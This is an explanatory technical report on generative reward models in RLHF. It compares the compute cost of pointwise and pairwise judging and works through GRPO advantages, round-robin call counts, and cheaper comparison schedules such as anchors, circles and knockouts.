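# Pointwise and pairwise generative reward models: the quadratic cost of comparison in RLHF and how pointwise scoring tries to avoid it

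## What is a generative reward model, and where does it sit in RLHF?

A generative reward model is a language model that evaluates another model's answers. Given a prompt and one or more responses, it writes an assessment that ends with a score or a verdict, which a program converts into a reward for training the other model. Developers use generative reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training a language model to give answers people prefer. Some of these reward models score each response alone, and others compare responses with each other. Scoring n responses takes n runs of the reward model, while comparing every pair takes a number of runs that grows with the square of n. Much recent work on these models tries to get the benefit of comparison with only the compute that scoring needs.

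*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard RLHF pipeline as three stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. Next, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) produces new responses, the reward model scores them in place of people, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. This report also uses the term RLHF when the reward model is a generative judge trained on human preferences.

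### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, illustrates where the reward model sits in RLHF. At each step, the trainer draws a batch of prompts, and the policy samples a group of n responses to each. The reward model assigns every response a reward, and the trainer turns the rewards into advantages. The update then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one. The next step uses new prompts and the updated policy, so it needs new rewards. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses and about 144,000 training questions, so a single pass through the data would require more than nine million rewards.

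The advantage of response i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

If four responses have rewards of 8, 6, 5 and 5, their mean is 6 and their deviations from it are 2, 0, −1 and −1. The squared deviations average 1.5, so the standard deviation is 1.22. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The update pushes the policy towards the response that scored 8 and away from the two that scored 5, while the response that scored 6 doesn't push it either way. Some software divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1 instead of n, which gives advantages of 1.41, 0, −0.71 and −0.71. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the update rule, lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate.

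The advantages depend only on how a response's reward compares with the others in its group. Rewards of 18, 16, 15 and 15 would give the same four advantages. Rewards of 10, 6, 6 and 6 also give the same advantages as rewards of 6.1, 6, 6 and 6, namely 1.73 for the leader and −0.58 for the rest. A lead of a tenth of a point therefore has the same effect as a lead of four points, even if the judge can't measure quality that finely. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group's rewards. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes dividing by the standard deviation as a trade-off. The division inflates the advantages in groups with little variation, and some researchers have proposed dropping it, but without it a hard question that the policy answers correctly only once or twice carries less weight.

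Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network, typically about as big as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO doesn't need this network because it uses the group's mean reward as its baseline. A response's advantage therefore depends entirely on how its reward compares with the others in the group. According to Lambert, this is why developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than earlier methods. Larger groups take more computation to score.

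### Scalar reward models

The most common kind of reward model, according to Lambert, outputs no text at all. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of a prompt and a response into a single number. They fit that number to human choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, in which the probability that response 1 beats response 2 depends on the difference between their scores:

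P(1 beats 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here σ is the logistic function. With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the formula gives response 1 a probability of 0.82. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.20 if people chose response 1 and 1.70 if they chose the other. The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes neither. In GRPO, the constant also cancels when the trainer subtracts the group mean.

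A scalar reward model is trained on pairs of responses, but once trained, it takes one prompt and one response and returns one score. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, people ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which yielded between 6 and 36 pairs for training the reward model. Scoring those same responses with the trained model takes between four and nine runs. Scoring a group of 64 takes 64 runs, and each run is short because the model generates no text. The quadratic cost therefore comes from generative judges that compare responses while the policy is training, not from scalar reward models.

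A scalar reward model gives a score without explaining it. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a word problem states that two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16, and gets the wrong total. A scalar model rated this solution 0.999 out of 1 for correctness. A judge that first wrote out its check of each step found the error and gave the solution 0.0015, averaged over repeated checks.

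### Judges that write

A generative judge starts from a prompt template. Many later templates were modeled on the one for comparing two chatbots in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Its instructions are to act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as accuracy, relevance and depth, and disregard the answers' length and order. The user's question and both answers follow. The language model then generates a short explanation and gives its verdict as the letter A, B or C (for a tie) inside double square brackets. A program searches the text for that pattern and discards the rest. Sometimes the pattern is missing and the call yields no verdict, which happened in up to 3.8% of cases with the weaker models in the 2023 tests.

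Zheng and colleagues used off-the-shelf language models to evaluate chatbots. GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This suggested that language models could also provide rewards, and in 2024 two groups trained models specifically to do so.

Mahan and colleagues built a judge that compares two responses. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which agreed with the preference labels in the UltraFeedback dataset 52% of the time when it answered straight away and 68% when it reasoned first. A scalar Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data reached 73 to 74%. To close the gap, they had the judge write many assessments, checked each verdict against the label, and trained the judge to prefer reasoning that led to correct verdicts over reasoning that led to wrong ones. This raised its agreement to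 73.9%, level with the Bradley–Terry model on familiar data, and it did considerably better than that model on kinds of prompts absent from the training set. In one example, two chatbots were asked to name two ocean animals, and one named two while the other named three. The untrained model favored the longer list as more comprehensive, while the trained judge picked the answer with two because the question had asked for two.

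Zhang and colleagues trained a judge that scores one solution at a time. The judge writes out a check of the solution and is then given the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The probability it assigns to "Yes" is the score. Averaging the scores from 32 sampled checks reduces the effect of mistakes in any single check. When this judge was used to pick the best of several candidate solutions to grade-school maths problems, the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

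The reasons developers give today are much the same, with more emphasis on computing power. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, point to critiques that people can read and to the option of spending more computation on a judgment, through longer reasoning or by combining several samples. A scalar model gains little from repeated sampling because it returns the same number for the same input every time, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces how developers moved from only prompting the judge, to fine-tuning it on examples, to training it with reinforcement learning. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that supplies rewards for CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a model in the hundred-billion-parameter class. When a reference answer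 exists, this judge compares the policy's response with it and gives a reward of 1 if the response is at least as good and 0 if it is worse.

Figures that Song and colleagues collected in 2026 no longer support Lambert's claim that generative judges tend to trail scalar models on reward-model tests. On RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors and distracting style, the generative judge J1-Qwen-32B scores 90.3% and the scalar Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 67.3%. On the older RewardBench, they are nearly level at 93.6% and 93.8%. On a set of human votes on chatbot answers, a different scalar model, DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, scores slightly higher than J1, 68.3% to 66.8%. The comparison is rough because these models differ in size and training data, but the advantage of writing out a judgment seems to be largest where there is an error to find.

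Accuracy on a fixed test may also be a poor measure of a judge's value as a reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares creative-writing judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that output only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size, but the verdict-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and another language model graded the resulting stories, so the result doesn't show that written reasoning is worse in general. It does show that a judge's test accuracy isn't enough to tell how well it will work as a reward.

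### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging

Judges differ in how many responses they evaluate at once. A pointwise judge scores one response at a time, often on a scale from 1 to 10. A pairwise judge compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes scoring each as well. A listwise judge evaluates all the responses in a set together and returns a score for each, a full ranking or, as *EvoRS* (2026) notes, only the top few.

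An invented example shows the difference in output. The prompt is "In one sentence, why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" Answer 1 is "Cold makes the starch in the crumb crystallise sooner, which turns it firm." Answer 2 is "The fridge dries it out."

| Judge call | Input | Written assessment | Extracted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, first call | Prompt and answer 1 | Gives the right mechanism in one sentence, as asked. | 9 |
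| Pointwise, second call | Prompt and answer 2 | Short enough, but drying is not the main cause. | 4 |
| Pairwise, single call | Prompt, answer 1 as A, answer 2 as B | A explains the role of starch. B blames drying, which matters less. | A |

GRPO needs a number for every response, so the pointwise judge's 9 and 4 can go straight into the advantage formula, but the pairwise judge's "A" cannot. With more than two responses, the trainer must also decide which pairs to submit and how to add up the wins. But the pairwise judge compares both answers directly, which can help when they are close in quality. If answer 2 had been nearly as good as answer 1, the pointwise judge might well have given both a 9, leaving no difference to learn from.

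The terms pointwise, pairwise and listwise come from learning to rank, the branch of machine learning that orders search results. In *Learning to Rank*, Cao, Qin and colleagues used "pairwise approach" for methods that learn from pairs of documents, and proposed a "listwise approach" that learns from whole lists. Liu (2009), in *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval*, sorted the field into all three categories. The labels described how a method treats its training data and measures its errors, not what the trained ranker does with a new document. Liu pointed out that most pairwise methods still learn a function that scores one document at a time.

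"Pointwise" and "pairwise" used to describe what a reward model learns from, but for language-model judges they now describe what the judge receives when it judges. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns from pairs and scores single responses, so it is pairwise in the old sense and pointwise in the new one. Usage still varies. Liu, Wang and colleagues call their judge DeepSeek-GRM pointwise because it gives every response its own score, even though one prompt can contain several responses. Song and colleagues list the same judge as pairwise. This report classifies judges by their input, so it counts DeepSeek-GRM as pointwise only when it receives a single response.

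Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. In the 2023 tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65% of pairs of very similar answers, and the other models did worse. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave four newer judges a hard test, choosing between news summaries that were matched in length and near-paraphrases of each other. Swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Letting the judge declare a tie and making it reflect on each criterion before deciding reduced the disagreement between orders by 44 to 65%. The more common remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and count a win only when the verdicts agree, which doubles the number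 of calls. Pointwise judging doesn't need this remedy, because it judges each response on its own.

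## Why does pairwise judging cost on the order of n² calls?

A single verdict from a pairwise judge makes a poor reward because it depends on which other response the judge saw. A mediocre response beats a bad one and loses to a good one. The straightforward solution is a round robin, in which the judge compares every pair of responses in the group and the trainer combines each response's results into one number. For a group of n responses, this takes on the order of n² calls.

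### From verdicts to rewards

Suppose the policy has written four responses, A to D, and the judge compares each pair in both orders. Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, give a response one point for winning in both orders, and give each side half a point if the two verdicts conflict. With invented results, the score table might look like this:

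| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Points | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| B | ½ | – | 1 | ½ | 2 | 0.67 |
| C | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 0 | ½ | 0 | – | 0.5 | 0.17 |

The points total is a Copeland score, named after a voting rule that ranks candidates by how many rivals they beat. Dividing it by the number of opponents, n − 1, gives the win rate. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the win rate as the reward in the GRPO formula. In this example, the mean win rate is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.26, so the advantages are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The Copeland scores give the same advantages because the factor of 3 cancels. If the judge also outputs a margin for each preference, the trainer can average the margins instead of counting wins, as *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does.

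A third option is to fit a Bradley–Terry model, which means finding the four strengths that make these results most likely. With a tie counted as half a win, the strengths come out at 1.38, 0.66, −0.66 and −1.38. They give A a 0.67 chance of beating B, 0.89 against C and 0.94 against D, which add up to A's 2.5 points. An Elo rating, familiar from chess, can express the same fit on a different scale:

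P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

*The Token Games* (2026) rates language models by having them set each other puzzles. It fits all the ratings at once, with one fixed at 1,000. If A's rating is fixed at 1,000, the others are 874, 645 and 519. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a pairwise judge whose round-robin results were converted to Elo ratings and used as rewards in RLHF.

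The fitted strengths give advantages of 1.28, 0.61, −0.61 and −1.28, almost the same as those from the win rates. Fitting a model therefore adds little when every pair has been compared. It matters more when some pairs haven't been, since a response could then have a high win rate because its opponents were weak. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) uses a Bradley–Terry fit for this reason. But a response that wins all its comparisons has no finite best-fitting strength, so the trainer has to add some limit.

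No set of scores can reproduce every verdict in the table, because B beats C and C beats D, but B only ties with D. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker case in which option a beats c, c beats d, and d beats a. The main argument for judging every pair is that averaging over all opponents limits the effect of any one such conflict, though it doesn't remove the conflicts. If the judge had compared D only with B, D would have looked as good as B.

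### Counting the calls

Each of the n responses can be compared with n − 1 others, but n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs to judge. Judging each pair in both orders, to control for position bias, doubles this to n(n − 1) calls. Both totals grow on the order of n², whereas a pointwise judge needs n calls.

| Responses (n) | Pointwise calls | All pairs, one order | All pairs, both orders | One-order pairs per pointwise call |
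|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 | 7.5 |
| 64 | 64 | 2,016 | 4,032 | 31.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 9,900 | 49.5 |

Adding a seventeenth response to a group of 16 takes one more pointwise call, but 16 more pairwise ones.

Researchers encountered this quadratic growth before they used pairwise judges in RLHF. In *Incremental Beam Manipulation for Natural Language Generation*, Hargreaves, Vlachos and Emerson (2021) needed to rank candidate texts while a model was still generating them. A pointwise ranker took k runs for k candidates, while pairwise Copeland ranking took on the order of k². The pointwise ranker also performed better in their preliminary tests, so they kept it.

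Pairwise comparison looked more attractive once the candidates were all fairly good. In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) built a model called PairRanker to choose among answers from 11 language models. Those answers form 55 pairs, so comparing each pair in both orders takes 110 runs. They found that adding up PairRanker's confidence margins ranked the answers better than counting wins, but noted that both methods take a quadratic number of runs, which can be a burden. Their remedy, already used in the earlier *PairReranker* (2022), was to compare the current best answer with each of the others in turn, which takes only n − 1 comparisons. Each PairRanker run also took little compute, because the model produced scores without generating text. Qin and colleagues instead prompted general-purpose language models to compare search results. Comparing every pair of 100 passages in both orders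 takes 9,900 calls per query, and they called the quadratic number of calls the method's clear drawback.

Swamy and colleagues brought win rates into reinforcement learning by rewarding each sample with the proportion of other samples it beat. In control tasks such as steering simulated robots, they avoided the quadratic cost by comparing each new attempt with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones. They pointed out that this doesn't carry over to language models, because answers to different prompts can't be compared with each other. The trainer needs several answers to the same prompt. GRPO already samples these, but the count in the table applies to every prompt at every step.

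### The cost of one training step

In the RLHF training described in the technical report for NVIDIA's language model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), each step used 128 prompts with 16 responses each, or 2,048 responses in total. A pointwise judge would need 2,048 calls to score them. Comparing every pair of responses to the same prompt would need 15,360 calls, or 30,720 if each pair were judged in both orders. NVIDIA considered this far too much computation for large groups of responses, so it compared each response with only two others.

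The number of calls understates the difference, because a pair call does more work than a single one. It reads two responses and usually reasons about both. Let p be the length of the instructions and prompt in tokens (the word fragments that language models process), r the length of a response, and c the number of tokens the judge writes about each response. The cost for one group is then:

| | Tokens read | Tokens written |
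|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | n(p + r) | nc |
| All pairs, one order | n(n − 1)/2 × (p + 2r) | n(n − 1)c |

With n = 16, p = 500, r = 1,000 and c = 500, the pointwise judge reads 24,000 tokens and writes 8,000. The pairwise judge makes 7.5 times as many calls, but it reads 300,000 tokens (12.5 times as many) and writes 120,000 (15 times as many). Writing tends to be the slower part, because a language model processes input in parallel but generates output one token at a time. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *RewardAnything* that ranking many candidates in pairs is computationally intensive, especially when the judge reasons first.

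The weak point of this model is the assumption that a pairwise call generates twice as much text as a pointwise call. That fits NVIDIA's judge, which discusses the strengths and weaknesses of both responses and then scores each one. But a judge that names only the deciding difference might write no more per call than a pointwise judge, and the ratio of text generated would then fall back to 7.5.

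Even so, judging can take more computation than generating the responses. In the example, the policy generates 16,000 tokens and the pairwise judge generates 120,000 to compare them. NVIDIA's judge also used about 22 billion active parameters per token, compared with the policy's 3.2 billion, so each token it generated took roughly seven times as much computation. It did save some computation by processing only the final answers and not the policy's reasoning, which can be far longer.

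### Parallel serving and prefix caching

The calls in a round robin don't depend on each other's results, so they can all run at once, as Qin and colleagues note. With enough hardware, judging every pair takes little longer than judging one. The total computation stays the same, but running many calls together can use the hardware more efficiently. When Wang and colleagues trained an image generator with groups of 16, the pairwise judge handled 7.5 times as many requests as a pointwise one but took 4.4 times as long.

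Parallel serving helps less in asynchronous training, where the policy keeps updating while responses and verdicts are still arriving. A pointwise judge can score each response as soon as it is ready, but in a round robin, no response has all its comparisons until the slowest one in the group has finished and been compared with the others. According to *Reasoning Arena*, these late comparisons make the training data more stale, meaning that when the policy learns from the responses, it has moved further from the version that wrote them.

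Prefix caching reduces the number of input tokens a judge has to process, but not the number it generates. Serving software can store its work on the beginning of an input and reuse it for another input that begins with the same text. If the instructions, the prompt and the first response come before the second response, all calls with the same first response can share that work. If each response in the example comes first in about half of its pairs, caching cuts the input tokens the pairwise judge processes from 300,000 to 136,500, of which 120,000 are second responses that it still has to process afresh. The pointwise judge's total falls from 24,000 to 16,500, so the pairwise judge still processes about eight times as many.

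### How serious is the problem?

The quadratic growth in calls is substantial but manageable for the group sizes in many current experiments. All-pairs comparison takes 3.5 times as many calls as pointwise judging at n = 8, and 7.5 times as many at n = 16. Wang and colleagues, who used groups of eight by default, concluded that the added time was modest compared with the gain in image quality. NVIDIA took a less favourable view, using groups of 16 and a very large judge that reasons at length. At these sizes, the compute each call requires matters as much as the growth rate.

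Avoiding all pairs therefore saves only a limited number of calls when groups are small. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) replaces the round robin with a tournament whose number of calls grows only linearly, but with eight responses it still uses 21 calls, compared with 28 for all pairs. Song and colleagues report that their pointwise judge needed 8 calls per prompt, while a pairwise judge needed 32. The pairwise judge compared each of the eight responses with four opponents, which took four more calls than a full round robin, so the saving would have been slightly smaller against a schedule that judged each pair once.

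The extra calls also provide more evidence about each response. At n = 16, each response's pairwise reward averages 15 verdicts, while a pointwise reward uses one assessment unless the judge scores the response repeatedly. A comparison between single pointwise scores and a full round robin therefore varies the number of judge calls as well as the judging method.

Judging every pair of 100 responses takes nearly 5,000 comparisons, about 50 times the number of responses. Song and colleagues use this example to explain the problem to general readers. Groups that large are more typical of best-of-n selection, where a system generates many answers and keeps one. Selection requires only a winner, not a reward for every response, so it can use fewer comparisons. *Reward Reasoning Model* includes tests with 32 candidates per question, where a knockout tournament finds a winner in 31 comparisons,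 while a round robin takes 496.

The quadratic number of calls is hardest to avoid when groups are large and every response needs a reward, as in *DeepSeekMath*, which samples 64 responses per question. A pointwise judge would need about nine million calls to score every response in one pass through the training questions, while comparing all pairs within each group would take about 290 million.

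## Can pairwise judging be made cheaper without giving up comparison?

Yes, because a judge can rank a group without seeing every pair. The comparisons only have to link all the responses, directly or through others, which takes as few as n − 1 comparisons for n responses. For a group of 16, that means 15 comparisons instead of 120, about as many calls as pointwise judging makes. But the rewards are less precise. When a response takes part in only one or two comparisons, its reward depends heavily on which responses it was compared with and on any mistakes the judge made in those comparisons.

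The table shows how many comparisons the main schedules require for a group of 16. Judging each pair in both orders doubles every figure except the last, where the judge reads the whole group at once.

| Schedule | How it works | Comparisons at n = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Every response meets every other | 120 |
| Circle | Each response meets the next, and the last meets the first | 16 |
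| Anchor from the group | One response meets all the others | 15 |
| Outside anchor | A response from another source meets the whole group | 16 |
| Knockout | Losers drop out until one response is left | 15 |
| Seeded knockout | Comparisons with an anchor decide the draw for a knockout | 30 |
| Swiss system | Four rounds between responses with equal records | 32 |
| Three knockouts | Each has a new random draw, and wins add up | 45 |
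| Merge sort | Short sorted lists merge into longer ones | 32 to 49 |
| Single list | The judge ranks all 16 responses in one call | 1 |

### Comparing responses in a circle

To train *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA arranged the 16 responses to each prompt in a circle. The judge compares each response with the next, and the last with the first, which takes 16 calls per prompt.

Each response comes first in one of its two comparisons and second in the other. If the judge tends to add half a point to whichever response it sees first, every response gets that half point once, and it cancels out when the trainer subtracts the group mean. The circle therefore controls for a constant position bias without judging any pair twice. It can't correct a bias that is stronger for some pairs than for others.

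NVIDIA's judge does more than pick a winner. It gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and then a ranking score from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). A response's reward is the average of its helpfulness scores from its two matches. If both responses in a match get the same helpfulness score s, the trainer uses the ranking score s_r to separate them:

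first response: s + (3.5 − s_r)

second response: s + (s_r − 3.5)

If both responses score 4 and the ranking score is 3, meaning a slight preference for the first, the scores become 4.5 and 3.5. With whole-number ranking scores, the smallest adjustment creates a gap of one point, so a near-tie can count as much as the difference between a 4 and a 3.

This judge is a hybrid of pairwise and pointwise judges. The circle works well only if a score means much the same in every match. NVIDIA trained the judge to reproduce people's helpfulness scores, which should help keep the scale steady. But if a response deserving a 4 gets 4.5 beside a weak answer and 3.5 beside a strong one, two equally good responses could end up a full point apart because of their neighbours.

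### Why the pattern of comparisons matters

On a circle, most pairs of responses are never compared directly, so a judge that gives only preferences can relate them only through a chain of other responses. A simple model shows how much precision is lost. In this model, each comparison measures the difference in quality between two responses with a random error of variance 1, and the trainer finds the 16 scores that best fit the measurements by least squares. If each response is drawn as a point and each comparison as a one-ohm resistor between two points, the error variance of the estimated difference between any two responses equals the electrical resistance between their points, known as the effective resistance.

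Resistances along a route add up, while parallel routes reduce the total. On a circle of 16 responses, two responses d places apart are connected by one route of d comparisons and another of 16 − d, so the resistance between them is d(16 − d)/16. This is 0.94 for neighbours and 4 for responses on opposite sides, with an average of 2.83 over all pairs.

With an anchor, the comparisons form a star. The anchor is one step from every other response, and the others are two steps from each other, so the average resistance between two responses is 1.88. In a round robin, any two responses are connected by a direct route with a resistance of 1 and 14 indirect routes with a resistance of 2 each, so the resistance between them is 1/(1 + 14/2), or 0.125.

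A round robin therefore takes 7.5 times as many comparisons as a circle but reduces the variance by a factor of almost 23. Repeating every comparison on the circle 7.5 times would reduce it only by a factor of 7.5. Much of the round robin's gain is possible with far fewer comparisons. If the judge also compares each response with the one four places further round the circle, it makes 32 comparisons in total and the average variance falls to 0.57, a fifth of the variance for the circle alone.

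*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2016) proves more generally that, for a fixed number of comparisons, the best achievable accuracy depends on the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which items have been compared. Stars, round robins and well-connected sparse graphs all come within a constant factor of the best possible accuracy. Circles get further from it as the group grows. With 64 responses, the circle's average resistance is 10.8, while the star's is just below 2.

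The resistor model assumes that every comparison is equally noisy, but in practice the noise varies. It also suits NVIDIA's hybrid less well than a judge that outputs only preferences or margins, because the hybrid's individual scores carry some information from one match to the next. Still, the model gives a good reason to prefer an anchor to a circle when the number of calls is about the same.

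### Comparing everything with one anchor

The simplest anchor is a response from the group itself. *Writing-Zero* (Jia et al., 2025) used one to train a model for creative writing. Its method, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), picks a random response as the reference and has a pairwise judge compare the others with it. A response that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and one that doesn't gets −1.

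*ArenaRL* (2026), which covers several schedules for training agents on open-ended tasks, describes this signal as coarse. If the reference happens to be the best response in the group, the second-best gets the same −1 as the worst. Averaged over many groups, however, a response that would beat 80% of the others gets +1 about 80% of the time, so its expected advantage rises with its round-robin win rate. BRPO therefore loses precision within each group but doesn't systematically favour the wrong responses.

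Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, also chose the anchor at random but kept the judge's scores. Their judge, the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, compares each other response with the anchor, or "pivot", in both orders and scores both responses from 0 to 10. This takes 2(n − 1) calls, or 30 for a group of 16. The full round robin takes 240 calls for the same group because it also judges every pair in both orders, although the paper lists it as "n choose 2" calls, which counts each pair only once. In their experiments, training with the pivot produced a weaker chat model than training with the round robin.

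One possible flaw in the pivot scheme is how it scores the pivot. Each of the other responses gets its score from its match with the pivot, while the pivot gets its average over all the matches. Suppose one response is two points better than 15 equal rivals, and the judge's two scores always add up to 10. If the best response is the pivot, every match ends 6–4, so it gets 6 and its rivals get 4. If a rival is the pivot, the best response still gets 6, but the other rivals tie with the pivot and get 5. The best response's lead over them therefore drops from two points to one just because the pivot changed. A judge with a steadier scale would reduce this distortion. *ArenaRL* averages its anchor's scores in the same way, but instead of choosing the anchor at random, it generates the anchor by taking the most likely token at every step and samples the rest of the group with more randomness.

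The anchor can also come from outside the group, usually from another model. This takes one more comparison, because all n responses now have to meet it, but it has several practical advantages:

- Developers can generate the anchor before training starts, and the judge can assess each new response as soon as it is ready, without waiting for the rest of the group.
- If the anchor always comes first, a constant position bias affects every response equally and cancels in the advantages, so judging each pair once is enough.
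- Prefix caching works well, because every call for a prompt starts with the same text. With the same text lengths as in the earlier cost example, the judge processes 17,500 input tokens for a group of 16, compared with 16,500 for a pointwise judge that also uses caching. A circle needs 32,500.

An outside anchor stays the same while the policy improves, which makes its verdicts less informative once the policy beats it most of the time. The information in a win-or-lose verdict is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the response's chance of winning. This is 0.25 when the two are evenly matched, but only about 0.05 when the response wins 95% of the time, so telling two good responses apart takes about five times as many comparisons. An anchor from the group avoids this because it improves with the policy. Graded scores also help, as long as the judge doesn't give every response the maximum.

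Choosing a different anchor does not solve the problem that *ArenaRL* calls a loss of resolution. The judge rates how much better or worse each response is than the anchor, but never compares the other responses with each other. If two responses are slightly better than the anchor in different ways, their order is mostly guesswork.

### Knockouts and other tournaments

A knockout tournament uses more of its comparisons on the strongest responses. Finding a winner among n responses takes n − 1 comparisons, because each one eliminates a single response. With 16 responses, the rounds have 8, 4, 2 and 1 matches, for a total of 15. Although there are log₂ n rounds, the total grows in proportion to n rather than n log n, because each round has half as many matches as the one before.

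Like *Reward Reasoning Model*, *PairJudge RM* (2025) uses a knockout tournament for best-of-n selection. Knockouts work less well for rewarding a whole group. If the reward is the number of wins, then in a group of 16, the eight responses that lose in the first round get zero, however good they are. Even if the judge never makes a mistake, the second-best response reaches the final only 8 times in 15. Otherwise it is in the same half of the draw as the best response and loses to it earlier.

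*ArenaRL* reduces this problem by seeding the draw. The judge first compares each response with an anchor to get a provisional order, and the knockout then pairs the highest seed with the lowest. The final ranking depends on how far each response got, with average scores breaking ties between those that lost in the same round. Seeding and knockout take n − 1 comparisons each, so a group of 16 needs 30. *ArenaRL* judges each pair in both orders, which doubles this to 60 calls.

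A double-elimination tournament, where a response is eliminated after two losses, takes about the same number of comparisons. It should be less sensitive to a single wrong verdict, but with a random draw it produced less accurate rankings than the seeded knockout. The Swiss system, common in chess, eliminates no responses. Each round pairs responses with the same record, and ties in the final standings are broken by how many matches each response's opponents won. With 16 responses, four rounds of eight matches take 32 comparisons.

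*ArenaRL* converts the final ranking into evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst. In a group of 16, the best response always has an advantage of 1.63 and the worst −1.63, no matter how much the responses differ. Rank-based rewards protect training from erratic scores, but they discard the judge's information about the size of the differences.

*Tournament-GRPO* repeats the tournament to reduce the effect of lucky pairings, shuffling the responses each time. A response earns a point for every win, and its total points determine its reward. Three knockouts of 16 responses take 45 comparisons. Eight take 120, as many as a round robin, but more of those comparisons involve the stronger responses.

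Another version shows the judge four responses at a time, and two of them advance. For a group of eight, this takes three calls per repeat, so eight repeats take 24 calls, fewer than the 28 in a round robin. But the number of calls understates the computation, because each call contains four responses. The judge reads 96 responses in total, compared with 56 in the round robin.

Call counts are also a poor guide to training time. For groups of eight, *Tournament-GRPO* gives these figures:

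| Reward method | Judge calls per prompt | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise (average of five methods) | 8 | 11.5 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 |

A single knockout used one fewer call than pointwise scoring, but training took five times as long. This may be partly because the second round can't start until the first has finished. Separate knockouts can run at the same time, which would explain why each additional one added only three to five hours. The wait between rounds doesn't explain why the round robin was slowest, since all its calls could have run at once. The times probably depend on the software and hardware as much as on the schedule, but they show that training with a linear number of calls isn't always nearly as fast as training with pointwise judging.

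### Sorting, and ranking in one call

A sorting algorithm uses each verdict to decide which pair to compare next. Merge sort starts with single responses and merges them into sorted lists of two, four, eight and then 16, each time comparing the responses at the heads of two lists. This takes between 32 and 49 comparisons. Qin and colleagues ordered search results with heapsort, whose number of comparisons also grows as n log n.

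Sorting needs fewer comparisons because it assumes that verdicts are transitive. If A beats B and B beats C, the algorithm places A above C without having the judge compare them. In the earlier example with four responses, B beat C and C beat D, but B only tied with D. After the first two results, a sort would have placed B above D without the comparison that revealed the tie.

Mistakes can also spread. If an early error puts a weak response at the head of its list, that response will keep losing in the next merge, and the better responses behind it won't be placed until the other list is empty. In a round robin, one wrong verdict changes a response's win rate by only one fifteenth.

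Yu and colleagues reduced the number of calls to one. Their judge, RewardAnything, reads a principle to judge by, the prompt and all the responses, then reasons about them and returns a ranking and a score for each response. With the same lengths as before and 500 tokens of assessment per response, the call reads 16,500 tokens and writes 8,000. It reads fewer tokens than 16 pointwise calls would without caching, and writes no more.

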